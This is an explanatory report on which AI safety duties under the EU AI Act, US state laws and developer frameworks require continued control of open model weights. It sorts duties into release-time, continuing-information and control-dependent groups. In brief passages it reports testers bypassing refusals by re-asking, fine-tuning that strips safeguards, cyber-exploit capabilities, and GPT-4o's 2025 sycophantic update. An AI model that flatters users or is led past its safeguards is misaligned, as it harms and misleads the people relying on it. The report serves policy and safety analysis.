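# Which frontier AI safety obligations require developers to keep control of model weights

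## Open-weight release and the rules at issue

Frontier AI safety obligations are duties that laws, official codes and companies' own policies place on developers of the most capable AI models. They deal mainly with severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Developers can complete some duties by the time they release a model, such as testing it, writing up the results and protecting the unreleased weights from theft. Other duties, such as monitoring how people use the model or withdrawing it after an accident, depend on the developer still controlling it. A developer that has published the weights for anyone to download no longer has that control, so whether it can comply depends on what each duty requires and for how long.

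### Weights, hosted copies and released copies

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Amazon's Ergo, which came out in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion of them, as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and uses the weights to perform calculations on them. Software for doing this is easy to get, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. They can also modify it, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and can add a skill or remove a safeguard.

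Most AI users never handle a model's weights. They use an app, or their own software sends requests to the developer's servers, and they receive only the answers. The copy running on those servers is called a hosted copy, and the developer can monitor it, change it or switch it off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an extreme case of a developer switching off hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide.

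No developer could have obeyed such an order for an open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone may download, because the developer can neither see nor change copies that others have downloaded. This is true even when a cloud company holds the copy and sells access to it, although that company can watch its own users. "Open source" is a stricter label. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves it for models that also come with their training data and code, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases met the data requirement in the standard definition. The difference matters little for safety duties, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

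Publication is irreversible because weights are ordinary files that other people can copy. A developer can delete them from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but not from other people's disks. Each copy is complete, works without any connection to the developer, and may appear on another site the next day. The developer can release a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw a model once they release its weights. AISI also counts this permanence among the benefits. Users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire, and they can run it privately without sending data to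 anyone.

A licence does not restore the control a developer loses by releasing model weights. Amazon's licence for Ergo lets people run, fine-tune and modify the model provided they follow an acceptable-use policy. But Amazon cannot see how the model is used on other people's servers, so at best the licence gives it a legal claim against the violators it learns of.

A developer may well have both hosted and downloadable copies of the same model. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, it offered the model through its own apps and programming interface and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Until the weights were released, customers could use only hosted copies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had already reduced the model's hacking ability.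 Moonshot needed to do this before releasing the weights, because it could not change copies that had already been downloaded. Amazon offered Ergo in both forms at once, on its Bedrock cloud service and as a download. Millward reported Amazon's position that customers who download, fine-tune or self-host Ergo are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their own deployments. Amazon could therefore carry out a duty to monitor "the model" only on Bedrock.

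### Where the obligations come from

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for the most capable ones, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

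In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have been enacted. Both define a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Both require reports of "critical safety incidents", a defined list of severe events. Some US bills, which would be binding only if passed, go well beyond these laws, with provisions on shutting models down, revoking licences or approving a model before release.

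The third source is developers' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. It described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write some of the practices into law. One of them is California, where SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, which can make a company's own commitments enforceable.

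### Who releases the leading open models, and how far behind they are

These rules matter because some downloadable models are strong. Most of the strong ones are Chinese, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. American companies have been catching up. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on 1 December, it compared the model with open-weight rivals including Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with Mistral Large 4 from France. Business use is growing too. Databricks, a data company, reports that open-weight models' share of traffic on a gateway it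 runs rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually expressed as the time since a closed model first performed as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag using a general index of model ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, scored 337, against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Kimi's weights were released and 93 days before Raschka's count. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Among earlier flagships, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so the figures show no steady narrowing of the gap. They also exclude any models that closed labs have built but not released. The research group Epoch AI,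 using its own index, measured an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

These figures probably overstate how well the open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Amazon's comparison shows the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On software tasks that Amazon had kept private, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable 78.7. On the longest of those private tasks, the best open-weight score was Ergo's 20.5, compared with 72.6 for Fable. Amazon ran these tests itself and had a product to sell, but that is unlikely to explain the size of the gap on the longest tasks.

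The lag in hacking ability bears most directly on safety rules, and the standard estimate of it is AISI's, from July 2026. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and finding software flaws, on which GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated company network that a model has to break into unaided, in a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because they rest on fewer tests. It also warns that the estimate does not predict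 how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a compatible view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, gives the newest estimate and places the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two institutes used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has widened again since July. Both are consistent with a lag of around half a year.

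Half a year is a short lag, and the open-weight models that arrive after it have weak safeguards. AISI's testers reported that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could reverse-engineer Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and produce attacks that succeed on a single click. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

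### The dispute

Advocates of open weights say that safety rules are designed around closed services and so favour the firms that run them. A company that hosts its model already keeps logs and can suspend accounts, so a duty to monitor use or cut off an abuser extends work it already does. A company that publishes weights cannot perform the same duty and can comply only by ceasing to publish. On this view, a neutrally worded rule can still determine who may compete. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares the wider worry to the early web, where one company tried to own the "front door". Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues from security instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that he argues systems which stop one attack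 can fend off millions more.

One answer is that the burden is mostly the same for everybody. Closed developers also have to test, document and secure their models and report accidents, and none of that work depends on keeping the weights private. Another answer is that open-weight developers may face a heavier burden, and should, because giving up the means of stopping misuse makes a model more dangerous. AISI's analysis lends this some support, describing the open release of models with dangerous capabilities as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The two answers are in tension, so anyone who gives both has to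 say which duties fall equally on all developers and which should not.

In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Eight days later, PYMNTS (2026) wrote in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* that officials were reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The exemption did not settle open developers' complaint about the framework, which the White House had not published. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

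Some people would go further and forbid open release of the most capable models. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Hedlin opposes a ban because he thinks Chinese models would replace American ones. But he expects open-weight models to need their own safety regime, because users can modify the weights and developers cannot recall them.

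## How to tell whether an obligation needs continued control

Whether a safety duty falls equally on all developers depends on what each can still do after release. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, patch it, revoke someone's access, and roll back to an earlier version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists much the same interventions and adds that none of them exist after an open release. This is true of the released copies, but the developer keeps some weaker substitutes, which are enough for some duties.

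### An update OpenAI reversed and a model it could not recall

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of what followed. The company watched early use and user feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and did not require users to install or agree to anything.

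Testing before launch had not stopped the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. OpenAI was able to correct the mistake because it still controlled the model after release.

A little over three months later, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases. OpenAI could return ChatGPT's users to the old model, but it could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b,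 which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

OpenAI also hosts almost no copies of gpt-oss. It doesn't offer the model in ChatGPT or through its API, and according to an OpenAI help page, it doesn't receive the data that people send to copies they run themselves unless they choose to share it. Other companies host the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names fourteen platforms and software projects that the company worked with before launch, including Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and Cloudflare.

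### What each power requires and what remains of it

To monitor use, a developer needs requests to pass through its own servers, where it can log each request and answer, link them to an account and look for patterns of abuse. After it publishes the weights, it can do this only for copies it hosts, and for all others it depends on indirect signs. OpenAI, for example, has a form for reporting gpt-oss output that violates its policies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2. It suggests that developers also study abuse of comparable hosted models, inspect the modified versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. Another suggestion is to build a hidden mark into the weights so that the developer can recognise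 models derived from them, although a determined user can remove the mark. The framework acknowledges that these techniques do not close the gap in what a developer can see.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor individual users, but it can still learn a good deal about the model's faults from outside researchers. Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with identifying the ChatGPT problem. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one because they have the weights. Many duties to collect or report information require only knowledge of such faults.

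To patch a model, a developer needs access to the copy that answers the user or to the software around it. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix changed only the instructions given to the model. Hosted services also screen requests and answers with filters, which the developer can tighten at any time. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily disable them. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe.

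A developer that no longer controls the weights can patch a model only by offering a corrected version, which users are free to ignore, as Bengio and colleagues note. These updates are probably more useful against accidents than against misuse. A bank whose chatbot leaks customer data wants the corrected version, but someone who removed the safeguards on purpose will keep the old one.

Revoking access requires a check that the user has to pass each time, such as an account login or a digital key. Someone running a downloaded copy faces no such check. The developer can close accounts on its own service, but beyond that it has to ask for help from others, such as a cloud company that can suspend a customer or a site like Hugging Face that can delete the files. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from such sites a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can find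 a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model as the main means of control left after publication.

A request to a hosting site is weaker still if the licence allows copying. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports that Microsoft released an image generator in July 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files. Microsoft later removed the model from Hugging Face. A user who had saved a copy around 30 July put it back there, unaltered and under the same licence. On the page for that copy, *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers to take it down if a rights holder asks. But the licence allows the copy, so Microsoft would be relying on the user's goodwill. Hugging Face does not track downloads of this copy, so Microsoft cannot use its page to count how many people have taken it from there.

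To roll back a model, a developer needs an earlier version and control over which version answers each request. After publishing the weights, the developer controls only the files on its own page. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

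Theft has the same effect on a developer's control as publication. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a developer whose weights leak like one that publishes them, because neither can shut down the systems that other people build with those weights. It advises developers who plan to publish to start with a hosted release, while they still have all four powers, and to wait long enough to see whether serious harm emerges.

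### The sorting procedure

A single provision of a law or company policy often requires some acts that need these powers and some that do not. Separating the two takes three steps.

1. Split the provision into single duties, with one required act in each.
2. For each duty, note the act, the copies it covers, when it falls due, and whether the developer must achieve a result, make a reasonable effort or only report what it knows.
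3. Ask whether a developer that has published the weights and hosts nothing could comply.

A company that monitors its own hosted service may appear to comply with a duty to monitor "the model" even though most copies run elsewhere. The developer in the third step therefore hosts nothing, so that readers can see whether the duty covers those other copies.

An obligation is a release-time duty if the developer could finish everything it requires by the time the weights are published. It is a continuing information duty if work continues after publication but consists only of gathering, updating or reporting information available to the developer. It is a control-dependent duty if only a developer that still controls access to the weights could perform it for all copies.

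Some duties cover only hosted copies, such as a duty to suspend abusive accounts on the developer's own service. They may involve a great deal of control, but they do not prevent anyone from publishing weights. A developer that publishes weights can still comply on any version it hosts, and the duty does not apply if it hosts none. Such duties are best marked "hosted copies only" and kept out of the control-dependent group.

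This invented provision, which contains four duties, illustrates the procedure: "A developer shall test its model for severe risks before release, monitor the model for misuse, report any death involving the model within ten days of learning of it, and end all use of the model if its risks become unacceptable."

| Duty | Copies covered | When due | Standard | Could a publisher that hosts nothing comply? | Group |
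|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks | The version awaiting release | Before release | Result | Yes | Release-time |
| Monitor for misuse | Unclear | From release onwards | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "monitor" | Unsettled |
| Report deaths | All | Ten days after learning of a death | Report of what it knows | Yes | Continuing information |
| End all use | All | When risks become unacceptable | Result | No | Control-dependent |

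It is unclear whether the monitoring duty requires continued control of the weights, because "monitor" has a wide range of meanings. Watching what every user does with every copy would require control, but a developer that has published the weights can comply if following public reports and studying known accidents is enough. The broader meaning is common among specialists. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, drew on three workshops about monitoring AI systems after deployment and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods including field studies and incident monitoring, neither of which requires the developer to see every request. The answer therefore depends on whether the obligation defines monitoring, lists acceptable methods or states which copies count.

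Duties of reasonable effort are harder to classify. Suppose the invented provision required only "reasonable steps" to end use of the model. A developer that had published the weights could delete its own files, write to hosting sites and warn users. This arguably complies, since nobody can reasonably demand the impossible. But one could also argue that the developer gave up better means of control, so a regulator should ask whether publishing was reasonable in the first place. This second reading would turn a duty to respond to danger into a limit on release. Until a rule or court decision settles the question, the classification should record that the answer depends on which argument is accepted.

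A "no" in the third step puts a duty in the control-dependent group only if a developer with full control could comply. Otherwise, the rule is a problem for the whole industry. For example, a publisher would break a rule that nobody must ever be able to trick a model into giving dangerous advice, but so would every other developer. Casper and colleagues describe hosted models too as vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Control also has practical limits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) claims only that developers of closed models can "in theory" restrict or block access when someone misuses the models, and Tse and colleagues observe that providers have a limited view of what their customers do with a hosted model.

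### Why two groups are not enough

Some duties continue after release but do not require control of the weights. OpenAI can receive a complaint about gpt-oss and pass it to a regulator without hosting the model or controlling the copy that caused the harm. Dividing duties by whether they end at release would be simpler, but it would group reporting a death with ending all use of the model, and so overstate how many duties open-weight developers cannot perform.

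Dividing duties by whether they need control puts reporting a death in the same group as testing before release, so a developer could wrongly conclude that its work is over once it has published a tested model. Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring even for models whose risks they consider broadly acceptable. They call for tracking a released model's impact "via available feedback channels", which limits the task to what a publisher can do but sets no end date. Someone has to read the complaints, decide which are credible and keep the documents current, possibly for years after the model has stopped earning money.

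The three groups also burden developers differently. A release-time duty may delay a launch, and a continuing information duty requires staff afterwards. A control-dependent duty may leave the developer with no lawful way to publish the weights, because it cannot regain control of released copies, however much money or staff it has. Anyone making an argument about burden therefore needs to specify which group they mean.

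A separate middle group also helps show where open-weight developers can comply, but less well. A developer will probably learn of a death that is reported in the newspapers. It may never learn that someone used a private copy to plan an attack that failed, though it might have found this in the logs of a hosted service. If a rule requires developers to report only what they know, open-weight and hosted developers both comply, but the regulator learns less from the open-weight ones. This is a reason to doubt how much such a rule achieves for open-weight models, but not a reason to call the duty control-dependent.

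### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably to assume that an ongoing duty requires control of the weights. People make it when their only reason for calling a duty impossible is a phrase such as "continuous" or "throughout the model's life". They can avoid it by naming the act that the developer could not perform without control. If no such act comes to mind, the duty is most likely a continuing information duty. Tse and colleagues, for instance, recommend continuous monitoring after deployment to guide the safe development of later models, and a developer could learn much of what it needs for that from outside research and public accident reports.

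Another mistake is to read examples as requirements. Rules often state a general aim and then list ways of reaching it, one or two of which may depend on hosting. Signs of this mistake are that the supposed duty comes from a list introduced by "such as" or "for example", or that the main verb is "consider" or "may". For models with a middling level of risk, the framework by Tse and colleagues lists several alternatives to immediate full release, including gated access for specific uses and release in stages. A staged release can end in publication, so treating gated access as compulsory would wrongly imply that the framework forbids publishing these models' weights. According to the framework, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

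One check is to delete the example and see whether the developer could still comply in some other way. The word "including" can introduce either suggestions or compulsory parts. "Safeguards, including where appropriate account checks" leaves the developer a choice about account checks, but "a report including the date of the incident" must contain the date.

People also stretch duties about hosted copies to cover every copy. The sign is that the rule refers to a "service" or to the developer's own deployment, but the person interpreting it writes "the model". The difference mattered for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented news stories about her. VentureBeat reported that Google removed it from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available through its programming interface. In *Blackburn Holds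 Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), published by her office, Blackburn objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect.

Google could easily have obeyed a rule to stop offering Gemma in AI Studio, and it stopped without one. But once people had the weights, it could not have obeyed a rule to stop Gemma from producing defamatory stories anywhere. Blackburn's objection is about this second kind of rule. The opposite mistake is also possible, as when a company switches off its own service and announces that it has withdrawn the model. Both mistakes come from not noting which copies a duty covers.

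### A hypothetical release

Applying real rules to the same facts makes their differences easier to see. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $600 million trains a model using 2 x 10^26 operations. It publishes the weights on 1 March 2027 and also offers a hosted version. On 1 June 2027, 92 days after publication, it discovers a fatal incident involving a copy that someone else had downloaded and modified.

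These figures are above the thresholds in the EU, California and New York, so the developer faces the heavier duties in all three places and exemptions for small companies do not affect the case. The hosted version matters because the developer may be able to perform a duty only on its own service. The copy was modified, so it is also necessary to ask whether it still counts as the developer's model under each rule.

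On 1 June the developer can search the hosted version's logs for similar activity. It can tighten that version's filters, suspend accounts or return its customers to an earlier version. None of this affects the copy involved in the death. The developer can ask any site offering that copy to remove it, and it can publish a corrected version and warn the people it can reach. It may not know who modified the model or how many others are running the modified version.

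If a rule requires a report within some number of days of discovery, the period starts on 1 June, and the developer can comply by reporting what it has learned so far. If a rule requires the developer to end all use of the modified copy, it can never comply, because it gave up control of the weights on 1 March, three months before the discovery.

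## Sorting the binding duties of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a powerful model. A developer that publishes them and hosts nothing can still perform most of its duties, which mainly concern testing, documents and reports. Two provisions are harder to sort. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate risks from the models' use, and that use continues long after release. Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a developer to recall a model.

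The duties fall on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its weights to someone else's repository is still the provider. Developers outside the EU, including Chinese ones, have the same duties. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

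### Documents, copyright and training data

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. One is to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Another is to give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers have to keep both documents up to date, so these are continuing information duties, but neither requires access to released copies of the model. For example, a developer can post the product information beside the weights without knowing who downloads them.

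It is less clear when developers can stop updating the documentation. The Commission requires them to keep it current throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with the main training run and covers development, market availability and use. The developer of a closed model can end all use by retiring it, but people may run downloaded copies of an open model for decades. The updates probably shrink long before then, because a developer that has stopped changing and testing a model has little to add.

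The copyright duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. The policy governs how the developer gathers training data, so this is a release-time duty that applies again if the developer trains the model further. The last of the four duties is to publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. This is also a release-time duty, except where the template requires an update.

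Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the authorities, which a publisher can do by answering questions. Under Article 54, a non-EU provider must appoint a representative in the EU before putting the model on the market.

### The open-source exemption

The Act excuses some open-source providers from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. According to the Commission, publishing a model already makes it transparent, but the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

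For a model to count as "free and open-source" under the Act, its provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The training data can stay private, so a model can qualify without meeting the standard definition of open source. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, so it cannot allow only research, forbid redistribution or require large users to buy a separate licence. It may require attribution, and it may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

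To keep the exemption, the provider also can't charge for the model. It can sell optional support, but it can't make people pay to reach the only hosted copy. Collecting downloaders' personal data counts as a charge unless the data serves only the model's security. The guidelines allow a provider to verify users before they download. Verification could give the provider a list of people to warn if it later finds a fault, but the list would soon be incomplete because the licence must let those people pass copies on.

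The exemption ends when a model counts as having systemic risk, normally above 10^25 training operations. The Commission writes only that an open licence is "not sufficient" for such models. The likely reason is that the exemption lets openness replace documentation, and published weights do not show which dangers the developer tested for or what it found. Most of the models in this dispute are at or near the threshold. The model in the hypothetical release, trained with 2 x 10^26 operations, is at twenty times the threshold.

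A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The provider bears the burden of proving that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as those models improve, so a developer whose open-weight model trails them by several months has at least an arguable case. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to leave the category.

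### The extra duties for systemic risk

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate their computing use before the main training run, so this duty usually arises well before release. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

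*Article 55* adds four duties. One is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. This duty doesn't require control of released copies. A developer can finish the main evaluation before release. The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, but the developer can run new tests on its own copy of the weights, including tests of how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

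Providers must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), but the AI Office applies most of the definition to models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The AI Office adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights. This is a continuing information duty. On 1 June 2027 the hypothetical developer could report the death, what it knew about the modified copy and the possible corrective measures, even if it could not apply them to that copy.

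The cybersecurity duty requires developers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Weights that a developer intends to publish need protection from theft mainly until publication. Under Recital 115, protection should cover the whole lifecycle only "if appropriate", which could allow a developer to stop protecting weights once it has published them. The developer must still secure its servers and any unreleased versions.

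The remaining duty is to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Assessment is a continuing information duty, because the developer can keep testing its own copy of the model. Mitigation is harder to classify, because Article 55 covers risks from the model's use as well as from its development and release. Recital 114 calls for "appropriate measures" throughout the model's lifecycle, and the Commission wants them to be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk.

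A publisher can mitigate risks without control of the weights. It can remove dangerous material from the training data before release, as Moonshot did with hacking material, and it can offer corrected versions later. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and neither the Act nor the guidelines requires a provider to be able to reach every copy. The Act's structure also supports this reading, because Article 53 expressly provides for openly released models with systemic risk and requires full documentation for them. If every such release broke Article 55, that provision would have almost nothing to apply to.

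Still, releasing a particular model's weights could breach the mitigation duty. Suppose the developer learned in June 2027 that its published model gave substantial help with building a biological weapon. A warning and a corrected version would not be effective against someone who wanted the old one, and the only adequate measure might be to stop people using it. In that case, the developer could have complied only by not publishing the weights. Whether the mitigation duty requires control of the weights is therefore best marked as unsettled. A publisher can probably do enough for most models, but for a sufficiently dangerous one the duty may amount to a limit on release.

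### Who answers for a modified copy

The fatal incident in the hypothetical involves a copy that someone else had modified. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations, that cutoff is about 6.7 x 10^25 operations. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 x 10^24 operations.

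The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers come close to the compute threshold. Fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing requests would normally take far less compute, so the person who modified the copy in the hypothetical almost certainly did not become its provider. A modifier that does exceed the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties, though a recital limits the provider duties to the modification itself.

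Below the threshold, nobody new becomes the provider, and the guidelines do not state whether the original developer is responsible for the altered copy. The Commission's reason for the threshold suggests a partial answer. It writes that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how very large modifications will change the risk. A developer can foresee the effects of small ones, particularly the removal of safeguards, so it should probably consider them in its assessment before release. Reporting the death would also be prudent. Neither step requires the developer to control the modified copy.

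Under a footnote to the guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who made a modification. In the footnote's example, a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. Because the developer still holds the weights, the change may count as the developer's own and form part of its model's lifecycle. Keeping control could therefore make a closed developer responsible for more modifications than an open-weight one.

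### Withdrawal and recall

The duties above apply automatically, but the European Commission's powers under *Article 93* create a duty only when it uses them. The Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It may also request mitigation measures, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

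These requests have more force than the word suggests. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes them as a way of enforcing the Act. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer, 3 percent would be $18 million.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. In *Article 3*, recalling a system means "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawing a system means any measure aiming to prevent its supply on the market. The Act treats a model as a component of a system, so neither definition strictly covers weights on their own. The terms fit better in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, where *Article 83* describes national authorities taking systems off the market if a provider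 fails to correct formal faults.

If the Court of Justice applied these definitions to models, the words "aiming to" would favour open-weight developers. A developer that deleted its own files and asked hosting sites and users to delete theirs would have taken measures aiming at a recall, even if most copies survived. The definition of recall also refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so on that reading a recall would not extend to someone running the model privately at home.

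The Act does not define the recall of a model, and a court might adopt a stricter reading that requires the model to go out of use, particularly after a serious accident. A developer that had published the weights could not comply, so recall would be control-dependent. The more lenient reading seems better supported, because a request must be "appropriate" and that word is hard to apply to something no publisher of weights can do. But the lenient reading rests on an analogy, so recall should be marked as unsettled.

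Restriction and withdrawal are easier to comply with because they concern supply, and a developer can stop its own supply. The Commission cannot use Article 93 to ask other sites to remove their copies, because the article covers requests only to providers, and a site that merely stores someone else's model is not a provider. An open-weight developer can comply if withdrawal means stopping its own supply and trying to stop everyone else's.

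### Enforcement since August 2026

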